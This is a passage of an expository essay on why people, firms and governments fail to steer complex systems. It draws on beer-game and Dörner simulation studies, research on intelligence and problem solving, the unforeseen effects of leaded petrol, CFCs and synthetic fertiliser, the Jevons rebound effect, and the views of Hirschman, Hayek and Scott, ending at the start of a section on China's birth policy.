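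The player who ran the factory for a team called Grizzly took no account of beer he had ordered but not yet received, and ordered about two-thirds of his shortage every week. His orders peaked at 50 cases, and he ended up with 69 in stock and hardly any buyers. The factory player on another team had a customer whose orders swung even more widely, but counted all the beer on order and ordered about a third of the shortage each week. That factory's orders varied less than the orders it received.

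Most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to draw the pattern of demand, they usually drew a steep rise to between 12 and 40 cases, followed by a collapse. Some refused to believe him when he showed them the cards. Many said they would have done better with a more accurate forecast, but a player who forgets the beer on order will order too much even with a perfect forecast.

In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, Croson and Donohue (2006) tested this by telling all the players how likely each level of demand was. Orders still swung more widely the further the player was from the customer. In a second experiment, players could also see one another's stocks, which reduced the effect somewhat, especially near the factory, but didn't eliminate it.

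In 2006 Fu and Gonzalez, at Carnegie Mellon University, found that players improved significantly when they played the game repeatedly, contrary to earlier findings. The players had the advantage of facing the same system each time, which someone who runs a country rarely has.

### Tanaland and Lohhausen

Players of the beer game make one decision a week and have one clear measure of success. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner wanted to study people in situations more like politics, where many things change at once, nobody explains how they are connected, and the goals conflict.

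In Tanaland, a computer simulation that Dörner and his colleagues first described in 1975, twelve students advised an imaginary region of Africa. Their task was to improve the lives of its farmers, the Tupis, and its herders, the Moros. They could order measures such as irrigation, fertiliser, tractors and medical care. The program linked about 50 variables. Funke's review of the field, *Komplexes Problemlösen* (1986), reports that the students' average IQ was 122 and that almost all of them wrecked a region that had been stable when they took over. Things often started well. Better harvests and medical care let the population grow, until it outgrew the food supply and people starved. The students tried hard and took more and more measures, but many gradually concentrated on a few problems and lost sight of the rest.

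Lohhausen was a much larger simulation, with more than 2,000 variables. In it, 48 students each spent ten simulated years as mayor of a small German town. At the start they learned, for example, that many young people were out of work, that transport to the surrounding area was poor and that the swimming pool needed new tiles. They could change taxes, housing policy, working conditions, leisure facilities and much else. They could ask the experimenter any question, and the experimenter entered their decisions into the computer.

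Some towns did well. Dörner's team combined objective and subjective measures into one score and compared the best twelve mayors with the worst twelve. The worst twelve had less money in the town's accounts, lower production and more unemployment. In a 1983 lecture, *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* ("Thinking and acting in uncertainty and complexity"), Dörner described how the two groups had worked:

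- **Goals.** Good mayors worked out what a vague aim such as a "better" town would mean and kept to their priorities from one session to the next. Bad ones behaved like a repair service, dropping each problem when a more conspicuous one appeared.
- **Questions.** Both groups asked similar questions at first. Later the good mayors asked fewer but more detailed ones, and often repeated the answer in their own words.
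- **Decisions.** Good mayors made more decisions and backed up each main measure with several supporting ones. Bad ones made isolated decisions.
- **Self-criticism.** Good mayors stopped more often to consider whether their way of working was any good.

Under pressure, poor performers in Dörner's simulations tended to become aggressive or avoid the task. Some punished a fall in production with mass dismissals. One reacted to news of a famine by saying that people would have to tighten their belts for the sake of their grandchildren. Others developed headaches, forgot their appointments or wanted to discuss the purpose of the experiment.

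It is hard to tell how far the habits caused the results. A mayor whose town is failing has more emergencies to jump between and more reason to panic, so some of the bad habits may have been effects of failure. Comparing only the best and worst quarters also makes the differences look larger than they would across all 48 players. The team had trained some of the players beforehand, which is a better test of cause and effect, but the results were much less impressive than the contrast between good and bad mayors.

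### Do intelligent people steer better?

Dörner said in his lecture that intelligence did not explain who did well. Education didn't explain it either, and scientists did no better than students of the humanities. More than thirty years later, Dörner and Funke (2017) again reported in *Complex Problem Solving* that IQ tests had not predicted performance in Lohhausen, whereas staying calm and being able to switch between analytic and more holistic thinking had.

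If this were true in general, it would seriously weaken the claim that intelligence brings control. People who reason well might find more means to their ends and still be no better at using them in a complicated world. Some researchers concluded that the games measured a separate ability, which they called "operative intelligence". But poor measurement can also produce a correlation of zero.

Each Lohhausen player governed the town once, and a single run depends partly on luck and on early accidents. Psychologists call a score *reliable* if people who take the same test twice get similar results. If the intelligence test is perfectly reliable and the game is not, the correlation that researchers can expect to see is

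$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of the game}}.$$

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliability of a single run is only 0.2, the expected observed correlation is about 0.22. In a sample of 48 people, chance alone often produces correlations of that size, so a researcher could easily conclude that there was no link. Testing mostly bright students weakens the correlation further, as testing mostly bright volunteers did in the forecasting tournaments.

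The games also hid how their variables were connected. In 1981 Wiebke Putz-Osterloh and Gerd Lüer used Tailorshop, a simulated shirt factory, to test whether this mattered. Players with higher intelligence scores did better when they had a diagram of the connections, but not when the connections were hidden. Leutner (2002), in *The fuzzy relationship of intelligence and problem solving in computer simulations*, found that the correlation between intelligence and performance was low among people who knew little about the subject, rose as they learned more, and fell again once they knew so much that the problem had become routine. People need some knowledge of a system to reason about it, and a new mayor of Lohhausen had very little.

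Later evidence has overturned the early claim. Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015), in *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and performance. Intelligence scores would account for a little under a fifth of the differences in performance.

The correlation differs greatly between kinds of task. In *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, Süß and Kretzschmar (2018) report a correlation of 0.58 for "minimally complex systems" and 0.34 for lifelike simulations such as Tailorshop. A minimally complex system has only a few variables, which follow simple rules and often have made-up names so that participants can't use outside knowledge. Each one is short, so a participant can do many, which makes the total score reliable.

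Critics object that these small tasks have lost what made the original problem interesting. Funke, Fischer and Holt (2017), in *When Less Is Less*, argue that solving many simple problems differs from solving a complex one. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* (2022) argues that the pursuit of reliable scores has made the tasks too simple. The objection seems fair, since a short puzzle with clear rules resembles an intelligence test, and people who do well on one should do well on the other. The 0.34 figure is probably the better guide to governing, though noisy scores must lower it somewhat.

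Süß and Kretzschmar also studied how reasoning helps. In Berlin in 1990, 137 school students ran the shirt factory twice, for twelve simulated months each time. Their results in the two runs correlated at 0.67, which is good for a game of this kind. Reasoning correlated with the combined result at 0.34, but general intelligence correlated with it at only 0.22, because it also includes abilities such as memory and speed that hardly matter in the game.

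Before they took over, the students practised briefly with the program and then took a test on how the factory worked. Scores on this test correlated with their later results at 0.51, more strongly than any measure of intelligence did. Once Süß and Kretzschmar allowed for knowledge of the factory and of economics, reasoning had no clear effect of its own. This suggests that the good reasoners did better mainly because they knew more about the system they were running, though a correlational study can't prove it. The explanation fits the shower example, where the bather gains control by knowing the length of the pipe. In a second study, 152 university students ran a simulated forestry company with 85 variables, and reasoning again predicted success.

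### From games to governments

Funke describes how Dörner and his colleague Franz Reither answered the obvious objections in advance in 1978. One objection was that anyone would fail at running an unfamiliar system invented by someone else, but they replied that politicians also have to deal with systems they don't understand. Another was that people in power know their field better than students do, but Dörner and Reither replied that officials often decide without such knowledge or acquire it only on the job. They accepted that groups usually make real decisions, but said they wanted to know what each member contributes.

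Funke notes that the first two replies depend entirely on the assumption that the simulations are realistic, which he doubts. The Berlin study gives one reason for doubt, which is that managers spend more than 80% of their time talking to people, while the shirt factory simulation has nobody to talk to. A real mayor must also persuade a council, win elections and get officials to do what she has asked. Experience also seems to help, since business executives did better than students when Dörner later compared them on a simulation of West African herders. These differences make it risky to estimate how often governments fail from how often students caused the simulated Tupis to starve.

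The simulations are also easier than government in some ways. A player gets honest answers to her questions, whereas officials sometimes hide bad results from their rulers. Her orders take effect without resistance, nobody works against her, and she stays in office for ten years with the same aims. Most real delays are also longer than a few weeks. The students' difficulties therefore can't all be due to the artificial setting.

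Sterman had some evidence from outside the laboratory. In American production figures from 1947 to 1987, output of raw materials swung more widely than output of consumer goods and lagged behind it, as orders do in the beer game. Sterman thinks real managers remember what they have ordered, and suggests that the information they lack is spread among their competitors. When office rents are high, each developer knows about his own building but not all the others that will open in the same year. A cleverer developer still wouldn't know this, but someone who collected and published everyone's plans could help them all.

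Sterman also noticed that different players produced very similar swings. The delays and the lack of information affected the swings more than the players' personalities did. If that holds for governments, replacing a minister with a more intelligent one may achieve less than shortening the time it takes for results to reach the minister.

Some governments already use the bather's solution. A rise in interest rates can take a year or two to affect prices fully, so many central banks set rates according to where they expect inflation to be by then, allowing for earlier rises that haven't yet taken effect. They still need the right model of the economy, however. In 2021 the US Federal Reserve expected high inflation to pass largely on its own, and it didn't start raising rates until March 2022, when prices were more than 8% higher than a year earlier.

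## Inventions whose effects their makers did not foresee

The Federal Reserve at least knew that it had to watch prices, whereas inventors often don't know which effects to watch. A new fuel or chemical can work as intended while causing harm that nobody is measuring, and by the time someone measures it, millions of people may depend on the invention.

### Five reasons for surprise

In his 1936 article, Robert Merton asked why the results of deliberate action so often surprise people, and gave five reasons.

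The simplest reason makers fail to foresee the effects of their inventions is ignorance. Some facts are unknown to everyone, and others would take longer to find out than a person can wait. Soon after the discovery of X-rays in 1895, Clarence Dally began testing X-ray tubes for Thomas Edison by holding his own hand in the beam. Nobody yet knew that the rays could cause cancer, which killed him in 1904.

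Merton thought that people also make errors with what they do know, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. At a factory in Oppau, Germany, workers used small charges of dynamite to break up fertiliser that had hardened in its silo. They had reportedly done this about 20,000 times without trouble. In September 1921 the silo exploded and killed more than 500 people. The factory had recently changed how it dried the fertiliser, which probably made the fertiliser easier to detonate.

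Merton called his third reason the "imperious immediacy of interest". A person wants one result so badly that he doesn't consider what else his action will do. When wheat prices roughly doubled during the First World War, farmers on the American Great Plains began to plough up millions of acres of grassland. The roots of the grass had held the soil in place, and in the droughts of the 1930s the wind blew much of it away.

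Other people act as their basic values require, whatever the results. Merton took his example from the sociologist Max Weber's account of Protestants who worked hard and spent little as a religious duty. Such people tend to get rich, and wealth makes it harder to keep living simply. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, noticed this among his followers and still told them to work hard and save, so values can produce an unwanted result even when someone anticipates it.

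Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it is about. Karl Marx predicted that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer. Merton argued that this prediction encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the trend Marx had described. Merton later pointed out that a prediction can also make itself come true, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads its customers to withdraw their money.

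*The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) describes all five items on Merton's list as cognitive limits on anticipation. Mica finds that later sociologists accepted, extended or dropped the list with little reference to one another. "Cognitive" fits ignorance and error well, since better reasoning can reduce both, but it fits less well when someone has a strong reason not to look for the effects or would have gone ahead even if they had foreseen them.

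### Leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, developed two of the most harmful inventions of the twentieth century, leaded petrol and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damaged the ozone layer. People knew very different things about the two inventions when they adopted them, but *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, treats them as the same error, made by a society willing to adopt promising technology without considering its possible consequences.

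Midgley first worked on a problem called knock. In a petrol engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air before a spark ignites it. Squeezing the mixture harder gets more work out of the fuel, but ordinary petrol then burns too abruptly, which makes a hammering noise and can damage the engine. In December 1921, Midgley and his colleagues found that a little tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead, stopped the knock. About three cubic centimetres was enough for a gallon of petrol.

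Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, so warnings came early. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, traced them through government correspondence. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service that the additive was a serious menace, because lead dust would probably stay in the air near the ground on busy roads. One official wanted experiments, but another objected that they might take a year and suggested getting the data from industry. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked about the risk to health, Midgley replied that his side had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. The companies were still confident that there would be too little lead on an average street to detect, and they put the fuel on sale in February 1923.

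General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the additive. The Bureau agreed to keep its progress out of the newspapers. It later agreed to let General Motors comment on its papers before publication, and finally to give Ethyl, the new firm that sold the additive, the right to approve them.

In October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive died, and 35 others fell seriously ill. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the fuel. To calm reporters, Midgley washed his hands in the pure additive, although about a year earlier he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

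The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925) records at length the speeches from a conference the Surgeon General called for 20 May 1925. Robert Kehoe, a scientist working with the industry, had put leaded petrol on the skin of guinea pigs and kept untreated ones for comparison. He found almost the same amount of lead in both groups, because the untreated animals had taken in lead dust from cans of the additive stored at the other end of the room. Kehoe said this had spoiled the experiment. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought it fairly illustrated what happens wherever people have such a poison lying about.

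*Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from the month before, in which Henderson accurately predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. At the conference, Alice Hamilton, Harvard's expert on industrial poisons, said that people could control conditions inside a factory but asked how they would control a whole country. She urged chemists to find a substitute. British chemists had found one for a fighter-plane coating in the middle of the First World War, after the coating killed twelve workers.

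Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would make a gallon of petrol go perhaps 50% further. He said that fears did not justify giving it up, and that the company would stop only if the facts required it. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, executives also falsely claimed that there was no alternative. Charles Kettering, the president of Ethyl, had told the same conference that engines could run on alcohol at high compression without knocking, but that most of the fuel supply did not allow this.

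Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. In seven months, the committee studied 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in two Ohio cities, and found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer and wider use might cause chronic disease that its short study could not detect, and it asked Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General. That research never took place, and Ethyl and the scientists it employed carried out the later studies under Kehoe.

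In fairness to the committee, most public health experts at the time thought there was too little evidence to justify a ban. Nobody had shown that exhaust fumes had poisoned a passer-by. Henderson and Hamilton were also warning of lead poisoning as doctors then knew it, but most of the harm turned out to be a loss of intelligence too small to notice in any one child. Still, they had correctly identified the substance, how it would enter the body and why people would be slow to notice the harm.

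Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, agreed in a private letter with a colleague's view that lead had no business in the human body, but he was afraid that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". He had considered the danger and decided that it was worth accepting, which makes it hard to blame poor foresight. In Merton's terms, his decision came mostly from immediate interest and partly from a belief in progress.

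Leaded petrol did widespread harm. In 1979, Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured the lead in the milk teeth of American schoolchildren who had never seemed ill. Those with the most lead scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least. As lead in petrol declined between 1976 and 1980, the average amount in Americans' blood fell by 37%. In 2022, Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. This figure is approximate because they applied the results of studies of children to a whole population.

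In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe how they drafted the first American health-based limit on lead in petrol, which dates from December 1973. Car makers were about to need unleaded petrol anyway, because lead ruins catalytic converters. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, though many small aircraft still use it.

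### A refrigerant chosen for its safety

In the 1920s, home refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if a pipe leaked. General Motors, which owned the Frigidaire brand, asked Midgley to find something safer.

Thomas Midgley began his search for a safer refrigerant in the autumn of 1928 with the periodic table, according to the magazine Invention & Technology. The known refrigerants were all compounds of a few elements. Compounds of elements further to the right were less flammable, and those of elements nearer the top were less toxic. Both trends pointed to fluorine. This surprised him, since many fluorine compounds are dangerous, but he and his colleagues soon made dichlorodifluoromethane, the CFC that became known as Freon.

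Testers of the new refrigerants wanted to know what would happen to a householder, repairman or firefighter who breathed in a lot of gas for a short time. Underwriters' Laboratories, an American safety organisation, exposed guinea pigs to different concentrations for up to two hours and then examined their organs. Freon did very well. Chemistry World's *Which chemist's work has touched the most lives?* recounts how Midgley announced it to the American Chemical Society in 1930, inhaled some in front of the audience and used it to blow out a candle, to show that it did not burn. Inhaling it was much less dangerous than washing his hands in tetraethyl lead, which he had also done.

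Freon was safe indoors because it reacts with almost nothing. For the same reason, it lasts about a century in the air, long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks off its chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom is not used up when it reacts with ozone, so each one can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone protects life on the ground from ultraviolet light.

Chemists did not put these steps together until 1974. Nobody could measure such small traces of CFCs in the open air until James Lovelock built a sensitive enough detector. He found them over the Atlantic in the early 1970s, and wrote in 1973 that they presented "no conceivable hazard". Midgley could hardly have foreseen in 1928 a danger that Lovelock did not see in 1973, just after discovering how far the gases had spread.

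Midgley could perhaps have asked where a gas that reacts with nothing ends up, but he would have had no way to find out. He would also have had to guess how people would use CFCs. *A historical look at chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants* lists plastic foams, dry cleaning, aerosol sprays and the cleaning of electronic circuits among the later uses. A refrigerator is supposed to keep its gas sealed, but a spray can releases all of it.

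The harm from CFCs was therefore a true failure of foresight, which Merton would have attributed to ignorance. Midgley might still have invented them even if he had been more intelligent. The people in charge of leaded petrol could have avoided its harm without any extra intelligence, by listening to Henderson and Hamilton. Governments also responded faster to the harm nobody had foreseen, agreeing to restrict CFCs 13 years after the 1974 warning. The first American limit on leaded petrol to protect health came 51 years after Clark's letter.

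### Fertiliser and explosives from air

Midgley was trying to improve cars and refrigerators, whereas the German chemist Fritz Haber was trying to supply crops with nitrogen, a problem that affected whole societies. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, but most plants can't use the gas because the two atoms in each molecule are bound so tightly. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that Chile's natural nitrate deposits, which supplied much of the world's fertiliser, would run out, and that wheat-eating countries would go short of bread within a few decades. He called on chemists to make fertiliser from the air.

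Haber did so by combining nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia:

$$\mathrm{N_2 + 3H_2 \rightleftharpoons 2NH_3}$$

The reaction turns four molecules of gas into two, so high pressure favours ammonia. Heat speeds the reaction up but also breaks more of the ammonia apart again. In 1909 Haber demonstrated a solution that used very high pressure, a temperature of around 500°C and a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being consumed. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, then scaled up the process for industrial production. The first factory opened in 1913 at Oppau, and fertiliser there exploded in 1921.

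Explosives also require nitrates. When war began in 1914, the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, and BASF promised the government that it would convert its ammonia into nitrates for munitions. Without synthetic nitrogen, Germany would probably have run short of explosives well before 1918. This was more a change of aim than a surprise, because chemists already knew that nitrates could be used in explosives, and the German state deliberately paid for the new use once the war started.

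The process has gone far beyond Crookes's aim of keeping wheat-eaters supplied with bread. The scientist Vaclav Smil estimated that it fed about 40% of the world's people at the end of the twentieth century, and Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues put the figure at 48% for 2008. In a world of a little over 8 billion people, those shares equal about 3.3 to 4 billion. Researchers make such estimates by calculating how many people farmers could feed using only manure, nitrogen-fixing crops such as beans, and other natural sources. The result depends on the diet researchers assume, because farmers could feed more people from the same land if people ate less meat.

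Without Haber and Bosch, people would probably still have had synthetic fertiliser, but it would have cost more, and fewer farmers could have afforded it. Norwegian engineers were already making nitrates with electric arcs in 1905, and German chemists had a method that used calcium carbide, but both took far more energy than the Haber-Bosch process.

Erisman and colleagues calculated that farming used about 100 million tonnes of nitrogen in 2005, while people ate only 17 million tonnes of it in crops, dairy products and meat. Much of the rest washes into rivers and the sea, where it feeds algae. When the algae die and rot, they use up the oxygen in the water and fish suffocate. Robert Diaz and Rutger Rosenberg counted more than 400 of these "dead zones" in 2008. Some of the nitrogen also escapes into the air as nitrous oxide, which warms the climate about 270 times as much as the same mass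 of carbon dioxide.

The early chemists don't seem to have expected this. Crookes complained in his 1898 speech that British towns were flushing nitrogen into the sea with their sewage, but he was concerned about the wasted fertiliser.

Farmers can reduce the damage by matching the amount and timing of fertiliser to what the crop needs, but they can't stop using it, because billions of people now depend on it. Prehistoric villagers likewise couldn't give up farming once their numbers had grown. Haber and Bosch achieved their aim, but nobody chose how many people would come to depend on their process.

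### Jevons and the rebound effect

Fertiliser lets farmers grow more food on each hectare, and people have used the gain partly to feed more people and livestock. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar effect with coal in *The Coal Question* (1865). He argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would make coal more profitable to use, so people would burn more of it. Many people had hoped these improvements would make the coal that powered Britain's industries last longer. Jevons reported that Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal needed for a ton of iron by more than two-thirds, and that their total use of coal had risen tenfold between 1830 and 1863.

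If both figures are right, iron production must have grown about thirtyfold. Greater efficiency can't account for all of that growth, because the Scots had also found rich new ore and railways all over the world were buying iron. Jevons's example shows that coal use can rise sharply while efficiency improves, but not how much of the increase the efficiency caused.

A simple model separates the two. People don't want fuel for its own sake. They want a service that it provides, such as heat or kilometres of driving. Let $\eta$ be efficiency, the amount of service from each unit of fuel, and let $p$ be the price of fuel. A unit of the service then costs $p/\eta$. Suppose that demand for the service is

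$$S = k\left(\frac{p}{\eta}\right)^{-e},$$

where $k$ is a constant and $e$ is the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which people increase their use of the service when it gets 1% cheaper. Fuel use $E$ is the amount of service divided by efficiency, so

$$E = \frac{S}{\eta} = k\,p^{-e}\,\eta^{\,e-1}.$$

If the price of fuel stays the same, energy use therefore varies as efficiency to the power $e-1$. The table shows what happens when efficiency doubles. If people used no more of the service than before, fuel use would fall by half. The rebound effect is the part of that saving that is lost because people use more.

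| Elasticity $e$ | Change in fuel use | Share of expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50% | 0% |
| 0.3 | −38% | 23% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.3 | +23% | 146% |

So Jevons is right when $e$ is above 1 and wrong when it is below 1. $e$ can be high for a factory owner whose whole business depends on the cost of coal, but it is low for someone who already keeps her house as warm as she likes.

For most household uses in rich countries, $e$ seems to be well below 1. In 2018, Alexandros Dimitropoulos, Walid Oueslati and Christina Sintek combined 74 studies of road transport. They found that extra driving cancels about 10% to 12% of the expected fuel saving at first, and 26% to 29% in the long run.

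But drivers who save on petrol may spend the money on a flight, and firms that pay less for energy can produce more. In 2021, Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of these effects across whole economies and concluded that they may cancel more than half of the expected energy saving. Some studies put the share cancelled close to 100%. These figures are much less certain than those for driving, because researchers have to model what the economy would have done without the improvement in efficiency.

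Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson found that lighting in Britain was about 1,000 times as efficient in 2000 as in 1800, and that each person used about 6,500 times as much light. Each person therefore used about 6.5 times as much energy for lighting. Incomes had also risen about fifteenfold, so people would have bought more light even at the old price.

Jevons explained the rebound in 1865, so governments no longer have much excuse for being surprised by it. As with the shower, they can also allow for it if they know how the system responds. In the model, if a tax doubles the price of fuel when efficiency doubles, the cost of driving a kilometre stays the same and fuel use falls by half.

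Jevons was less successful at predicting Britain's future. He thought more expensive coal would end the country's growth, because he saw no adequate substitute. British coal output did peak in 1913, but the country got richer as oil and gas replaced coal.

### Hirschman's objection to perverse effects

People who cite Jevons often go further and claim that saving energy is pointless or makes things worse. The economist Albert Hirschman distrusted arguments of this kind. His *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988) identifies three standard objections to reform: that it will bring about the opposite of its aim (perversity), change nothing (futility), or endanger something valuable that people already have (jeopardy).

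Hirschman found the perversity argument in Edmund Burke's attack on the French Revolution in 1790, in complaints in the 1830s that English poor relief created poverty, and in Charles Murray's attack on American welfare in 1984. He also found it in the work of Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer whose group created the beer game. Forrester had argued that the human mind isn't adapted to understanding social systems and that programmes sometimes produce the opposite of what was intended. Hirschman thought Forrester's argument restated the old doctrine of a vengeful Providence, replacing God with feedback loops.

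He did not deny that perverse effects occur, but he thought they were much rarer than critics of reform claim. Predictions of perverse effects appeal to people partly because it is flattering to see what everyone else has missed. They also make the world look more predictable than it is. Someone who announces that a policy will backfire claims to know what will happen, although the idea of unintended consequences is supposed to remind us that we can't be sure.

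Hirschman thought that side effects more typically cancel only part of a policy's benefit. Some drivers may take more risks when they wear seat belts, but probably not enough to cancel all the lives the belts save. Many policies have few side effects. For example, nobody is likely to blind himself to qualify for a disability benefit. Some side effects are welcome, and we seldom discuss them because they don't require anyone to act.

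Hirschman had also checked such a claim himself. Most local accounts of a 1936 Colombian land reform said that it had hurt the tenants it was supposed to help, because landowners evicted them. When he examined the record, he concluded that the law had also done a good deal of good.

*The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) notes that objections of this kind come from both left and right, and Hirschman himself expected progressives to use them against policies they disliked.

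The inventions mostly support him, because none of them achieved the opposite of its aim. Tetraethyl lead stopped knock, Freon made refrigerators safer, ammonia fed people, and more efficient cars save fuel, though less than engineers expect. The harm was to children's brains, the ozone layer and rivers, which the inventors had not been trying to improve. The rebound effect comes closest to a perverse effect, but the evidence usually points to a reduced saving. "Futility" would be a fair description if the highest estimates for whole economies are right.

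Some of the side effects were welcome. Dayton Innovation Legacy's *Thomas Midgley, Jr* credits CFCs with helping to bring vaccines, which have to stay cold, to millions of people in the tropics. People whose homes are warmer because of a rebound in energy use are also better off, even if they save less energy than a planner wanted.

Hirschman's argument that perverse effects are unlikely to last is less convincing. He reasoned that governments make policy in small, repeated steps and learn from each one. This is plausible for a welfare benefit or a speed limit, where officials can see results within a few years. But this kind of learning did not work for leaded petrol, which spread across the world while doctors had no easy way to see its effects.

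Leaded petrol also complicates Hirschman's picture of who uses which rhetoric. There, the reformers warned of side effects, and Rosner and Markowitz argue that Howard's appeal to industrial progress made the reformers look like reactionaries. Someone who had learned to distrust every warning about progress might have taken Howard's side. Hirschman did not recommend such distrust, and told reformers to take extra care to guard against harmful effects. But that care depends on someone independent checking the results. The scientists of 1925 had asked for independent checks, but for decades the company that sold the lead did the checking.

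## Governments that planned the course of a whole society

Unlike the firms that sold leaded petrol, which wanted to make money, some governments have tried to use knowledge of society to set its course for decades, as Comte had hoped. Several of these attempts were catastrophes, but at least one achieved most of its leaders' aims.

### Facts that never reach the planner

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that even a brilliant planner would fail for lack of information. He starts with an imaginary planner who knows every resource, every method of production and everything people want. This planner would only have to solve a problem of logic, and economists can write down the conditions that a solution must meet. Real planners never have all this knowledge, because it is scattered among millions of people. For example, a manager knows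 that one of his machines is idle, and a shipper knows which steamer has an empty hold this week.

Hayek argued that if planners based a plan on reports from everyone, it would soon be out of date because the facts change from day to day. Statisticians also have to lump together things that differ in quality and location, and a decision may depend on those differences.

He thought prices solve most of this problem. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers around the world use less of it, although hardly any of them know why the price rose. Each manufacturer has to watch only a few prices.

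The argument works best for everyday decisions about things that people buy and sell. Hayek accepted that a well-chosen group of experts may have the best scientific knowledge, so he gives a government no reason to ignore its doctors on vaccination. Prices also leave out harm to bystanders, such as the damage leaded petrol did to children. And companies do a great deal of planning themselves, some of them with more employees than a small country has people.

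In the 1960s the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that computers could now solve the planner's equations. That would help a planner who had the facts, but Hayek argued that planners don't have them. Modern governments and firms can collect far more facts than anyone could in 1945. This weakens Hayek's case but doesn't refute it, because a shopkeeper, for example, may not know what she would do about a shortage until it happens.

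Hayek's alternative to central planning doesn't give anyone control over a society's future either. He admired prices because they let people coordinate without conscious direction. A country that followed his advice might well become rich without anyone having chosen what sort of country it became.

### Changing society to make it easier to measure

The American political scientist James Scott noticed in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments often respond to their ignorance of a society by rearranging it until they can measure it. He calls this making a society "legible", and his examples include permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers. A register that lists one owner for each field can abolish a village's shared grazing rights, because courts enforce what is in the register.

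Scott's model for this process is the forestry that officials developed in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. They wanted a steady income from timber, so they ignored the plants, animals and villagers in the forest and counted only the wood. Foresters then replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, all the same age, which were easy to count and cut. The first crop grew very well, partly because the old forest had left rich soil behind. The second was often much poorer, but a crop takes about eighty years to mature, so the foresters who planted the first one did not live to see the decline.

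Scott accepts that governments need simplified records for pensions and public health as much as for conscription. In his view, the worst disasters also require "high modernism", which is extreme confidence that experts can redesign society scientifically, together with an authoritarian state willing to impose the design and a population too weak to resist. He finds this combination in Soviet collectivisation, China's Great Leap Forward and Tanzania's forced resettlement of at least five million people in the 1970s. Tanzanian officials preferred to put the new villages along roads, where they were easy to reach, even if the farmers' fields were miles away.

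Scott argues that such schemes fail because every formal plan depends on informal know-how that it leaves out. For example, workers can slow down a factory without striking by following every rule to the letter.

Levy (2010) thinks Scott takes planners more seriously than Hayek did. Scott's planners remake society so that they can know it, and they often learn much of what they need to administer it. On this account, a planner may meet her target and still ruin something she wasn't measuring. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, nonetheless reads Scott's book as the last stage of the Austrian economists' long campaign against central planning. Scott rejected Hayek's politics and argued that big companies and markets also reduce local variety when doing so is profitable.

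*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* objects that Scott blames too many things. It compares his list of causes to an explanation of wildfires that names dry brush, drought, wind and "a committed arsonist", who stands for the authoritarian state. Scott concedes part of this, since he says that the same ambitions can lead to useful reform where planners have to bargain with citizens. In his chapter *Authoritarian High Modernism*, he lists Lenin alongside Jean Monnet, who planned France's recovery after 1945 and helped to found what became the European Union. Monnet needed parliaments to agree, and his planning did not lead to disaster.

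Scott also chose his main cases because they had failed. He drafted a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American programme of dams and regional development, but cut it to shorten the book. We can use his cases to explain how planners go wrong, but not to estimate how often they do.

### A missile scientist and China's birth rate

China's one-child policy fits all four of Scott's conditions. It is easier to judge than most such plans because the planners had a precise target of keeping the population to 1.2 billion in 2000.

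Births had already fallen sharply before the policy began. China's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if the birth rates of a single year applied throughout her life, fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.8 in 1979. During those years, the government ran a campaign called "later, longer, fewer", which urged people to marry later, leave longer gaps between births and have no more than two children in cities or three in the countryside.

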